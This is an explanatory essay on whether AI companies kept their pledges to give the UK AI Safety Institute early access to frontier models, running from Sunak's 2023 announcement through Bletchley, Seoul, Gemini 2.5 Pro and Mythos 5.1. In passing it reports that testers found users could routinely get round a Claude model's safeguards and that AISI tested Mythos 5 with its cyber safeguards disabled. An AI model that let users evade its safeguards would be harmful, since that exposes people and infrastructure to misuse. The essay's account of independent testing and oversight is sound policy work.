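Reporters were unsure what Sunak had obtained. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* said it was unclear what the companies would share and that Britain would not necessarily see whole models or their code. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) acknowledged that Britain might learn how to evaluate these systems before any law forced companies to be open elsewhere in Europe. But it warned that, in a country with no AI law, the companies could shape the safety rules for their own products while helping officials understand those products.

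Clark had the same fear, although he worked for one of the companies. He expected firms to lobby the Taskforce hard, and thought that by default they would achieve "mass regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the people meant to oversee it. His remedy was technical staff, because officials who can't test a model themselves have to believe what its maker tells them. That is a good argument for the access deal, but only if officials can risk annoying the companies, and the quarrel over weights suggested that they couldn't. Concern about influence arose again in 2025, when Sunak sought to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* acknowledged a "reasonable concern" that people might see the job as giving the company unfair access to government.

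The New Statesman thought British policy had not changed, or not yet. It compared the speech with the April announcement of the £100 million, noted that Sunak had proposed no new regulation, and concluded that he was keeping to the light-touch strategy, though he now took more care to acknowledge the dangers. The law firm Stephenson Harwood disagreed. Its *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) described a continuing move away from putting innovation first and towards more regulation, while accepting that the labs were giving access voluntarily. The New Statesman had the better case, because nothing Sunak announced placed a legal duty on anyone. On stage with Hassabis, he still praised Britain's "principles first" approach, much as the white paper had.

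The trade union Prospect complained that Sunak had ignored workers. Its research director, Andrew Pakes, cited the union's polling, in which 60% of people wanted proper regulation of AI at work (*Sunak tech speech was a missed opportunity*, 2023). Sunak did acknowledge at the conference that people were worried about their jobs, but he said the country had "grappled with these things in the past" and talked about education and retraining.

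Labour also made jobs its main theme. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, appeared at the same event on 13 June. City A.M.'s *What we learned from Keir Starmer on AI* described him as "light on threats of existential wipeout". He warned that without proper regulation, AI could cost thousands of people their jobs, and he expected the effects within 12 to 18 months rather than in five years or more. UKTN (2023) reported that he wanted Britain to "fast forward" on regulation.

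Starmer went further than Sunak on regulation. According to Tech Monitor, he told the conference that Britain was "nowhere near where we need to be on regulation". He wanted an overarching framework in place of piecemeal rules for each sector, and said that "foundation AI needs regulation", possibly with licences for developers. A licensing system could have made voluntary access for testers a condition of doing business, though Starmer did not say so. In a text his party released the night before, carried in LBC's *Put ‘public good’ at heart of AI and new tech* (2023), he warned that "we won't have credibility on the world stage" if Sunak's ambitions were not matched by action at home.

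## Were the two promises kept?

Sunak hosted his summit on time. On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site north of London. The promise of access to models is harder to judge, because the companies gave the government some models early and others late or not at all, and neither side published the terms.

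### The summit against the June plan

The United States had promised in June to attend "at a high level", and it sent Kamala Harris, the vice-president, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. That kept the promise, though Biden did not attend. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader besides Sunak who came, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

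Sunak went beyond the June plan by inviting China, since Downing Street had spoken only of "like-minded" countries. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. It did not join the second day's agreement on testing models (Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*). Sunak told reporters that the invitation "wasn't an easy decision" and that he could not be sure China would stick to what it had signed (UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*).

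In the Declaration, the participants described the gravest risks of AI, said that developers were responsible for making powerful systems safe, and promised to cooperate. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that officials did not even try to agree on enforceable rules, and Quartz noted that binding regulation had never been a goal. The summit therefore delivered the modest version of the June plan, a discussion rather than agreed safety measures. It also produced two things Sunak had not promised in June, an international scientific report on AI led by Yoshua Bengio and further summits in South Korea and France.

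Sunak had less success in putting Britain in the lead. A week before the summit, he announced that Britain would turn the Taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute. On the summit's opening day, Raimondo announced an American one, and Harris gave a speech on American policy in another part of London, where it would get more press attention. Two days before the summit, Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to share safety test results with the federal government, which Britain was still asking them to do voluntarily. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive". British and American officials denied any friction, and one British official said that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier. But Raimondo told the summit that "we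 will compete as nations".

Sunak did not make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, as he had hoped. The Bletchley summit did not create a regulator. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* described the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as a "global hub", but it could only run tests, not make rules. Sunak's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI law for the coming session of Parliament. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

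### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul

On the second day Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models together "before they are released". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" Britain had to their models. This went further than the three labs' June pledge, and the November participants also included Amazon Web Services, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI.

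The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is much weaker than the speech. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, but no company promised to hand over a model, and the text contains nothing about access. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Most frontier models are developed in the United States. Countries where a model is only used kept their existing responsibility to protect their citizens but gained no right to test it.

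The UK government nonetheless described the text in stronger terms, writing in the chair's summary of the summit that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that nobody had said which models governments would test, or when. Perrigo added that Sunak had not explained how the deal differed from June's, if it did. Hassabis and Amodei welcomed the new institute in the official press release, but neither promised it access to a model. TIME later described the deal in firmer terms, writing that nine companies had agreed to share their models with government institutes "for pre-deployment testing".

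Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made further promises in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the follow-up summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and Britain. They undertook to assess the risks of their models before deploying them, to publish a safety framework, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. These promises were also voluntary, but they were set out in a detailed public text about the companies' own conduct. The text is loose enough on outside testing that a company could comply without ever giving AISI a model. Companies agreed to take account of evaluations by independent testers and their "home governments" as appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risk.

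### What AISI was given to test

The first model AISI is known to have tested before release was Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in early 2024. Three people with knowledge of the test told TIME about it, and two of them said the testers had found no significant new risks. But TIME didn't publish this until January 2025, so for most of 2024 the public had little evidence that the labs were cooperating.

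In April 2024 Politico reported that the promises mostly hadn't been kept. Its sources said that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving AISI access to them, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting AISI test them first. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind had given pre-deployment access. Anthropic's Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

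People at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, privately disputed the report, saying that it was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing unreleased models. They said they could not give details because information about unreleased models was secret. These denials are anonymous and second-hand, and they do not show what the companies had promised. They are also hard to reconcile with Clark's on-the-record remarks, which suggest that Anthropic, at least, had not yet worked out how to share such models.

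The labs' cooperation became more visible later that year. Anthropic said in its launch documents that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI said the same of its o1 model. AISI and its American counterpart also jointly tested a version of Claude. They found it better than any other model they had tried at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. By January 2025, according to TIME, AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that were not yet public.

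But outsiders could not tell whether the tests had made any model safer. AISI often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Irving, its chief scientist, said that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so AISI could find dangers but could not certify a model as safe. The US institute had clearer written terms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute.

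### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google, which had the best record in Politico's account, later drew the most criticism. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing details of its safety testing. It called the release "experimental" and published a short safety document some weeks later. Google at first did not answer journalists who asked whether it had shown the model to any government. It eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it.

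On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked the company to clarify its commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model.

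Much of this dispute is about what counts as a release. If an experimental version that the public can use is a deployment, Google deployed the model before telling the public how it had assessed the risks. If only the final version counts, AISI had the model in time. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described campaigners' worry that Google was failing in its commitments through a "novel way to release new models". The campaigners' argument is stronger, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a company could otherwise choose when its duties begin by labelling a model experimental.

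### Did anyone break a promise?

The accusations of bad faith are about agreements made after the June 2023 pledge. Critics who said in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken their word meant the Bletchley agreement of November 2023, and the parliamentarians relied on the commitments made in Seoul. The June pledge would be a weak basis for such an accusation because it was loosely worded, and Meta had not made it.

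Defenders of the companies argue that nobody has produced a written promise to give AISI unreleased models. The Bletchley text does not contain one, and the stronger versions of the pledge come from Sunak and his officials, who had reason to make the summit sound like a success. The defenders also argue that falsely accusing companies of breaking promises weakens their incentive to keep the ones they do make.

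The other side points to how the companies behaved. Their executives were at Bletchley when Sunak announced the deal and did not correct him. People in AI policy, including some at AISI, believed the labs had committed themselves. When Politico asked about access in 2024, the companies cited practical difficulties and did not deny having made an agreement. TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting in May 2023 also suggests there was a spoken promise. A company that knows a government is relying on its word and says nothing bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding.

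The executives probably did agree to something in conversation, and their companies then avoided writing it down. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of the spirit of the deal in early 2024 and came closer to it later that year. But the government also left the agreement ambiguous. It could have published precise terms in June or November 2023 but chose to announce a success instead.

### Mythos and the White House

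By 2026 AISI had better access than the June pledge required. In April Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI was the only body outside America that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety. AISI published an evaluation within a week, warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. In July its staff ran a test that an ordinary customer could not have run. They tested a successor, Mythos 5, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) confirms.

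But the American government was beginning to control who could see such models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a June executive order that asked developers to give Washington a voluntary preview of powerful models before any other "trusted partner" saw them. The same month, the United States temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations, but not for AISI.

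*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. That can't be right if Politico's account of Claude 3 was accurate, but the exclusion did break with recent practice. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

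The reason became clearer later that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had written at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners as quickly as possible, so it may have wanted to share the model but felt unable to. Either way, Britain got neither early nor priority access to Mythos 5.1, which makes this a clearer failure of the June 2023 pledge than anything in the Politico or Gemini disputes.

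The Trump administration then reversed its decision, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the reversal, confirmed it the next day. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such arrangement would last (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

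If a company refuses access, AISI can still test models whose weights are public without asking anyone. It found that recent open models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models can therefore partly make up for a refusal, but a warning that comes months after a dangerous ability first appears is far less useful than one that comes before.

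### Still no law

No British law requires a company to give AISI access to its models. AISI relies on voluntary arrangements, including the Google DeepMind memorandum on access and a newer one on joint research. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic would "continue to work closely" with it, according to the UK government, but that promise is also voluntary.

At the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak said of AI companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework" and, according to Bracknell News, that binding requirements would probably be necessary in time. He had introduced none when he lost the general election in July 2024. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, which had both taken part in his Bletchley testing agreement. He said he would give the money to the Richmond Project, a numeracy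 charity that he and his wife had founded. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office.

On the day Sunak announced the testing deal, Labour went further and said that in government it would make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release. More than two years after taking office, it had not passed such a law. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not announce a bill on access. On the same day, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice.

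Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister in late 2026, has sought international agreement first, as Sunak did. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before any dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill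 in September. Until Parliament passes one, AISI can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees and, for American models, the White House does not object.
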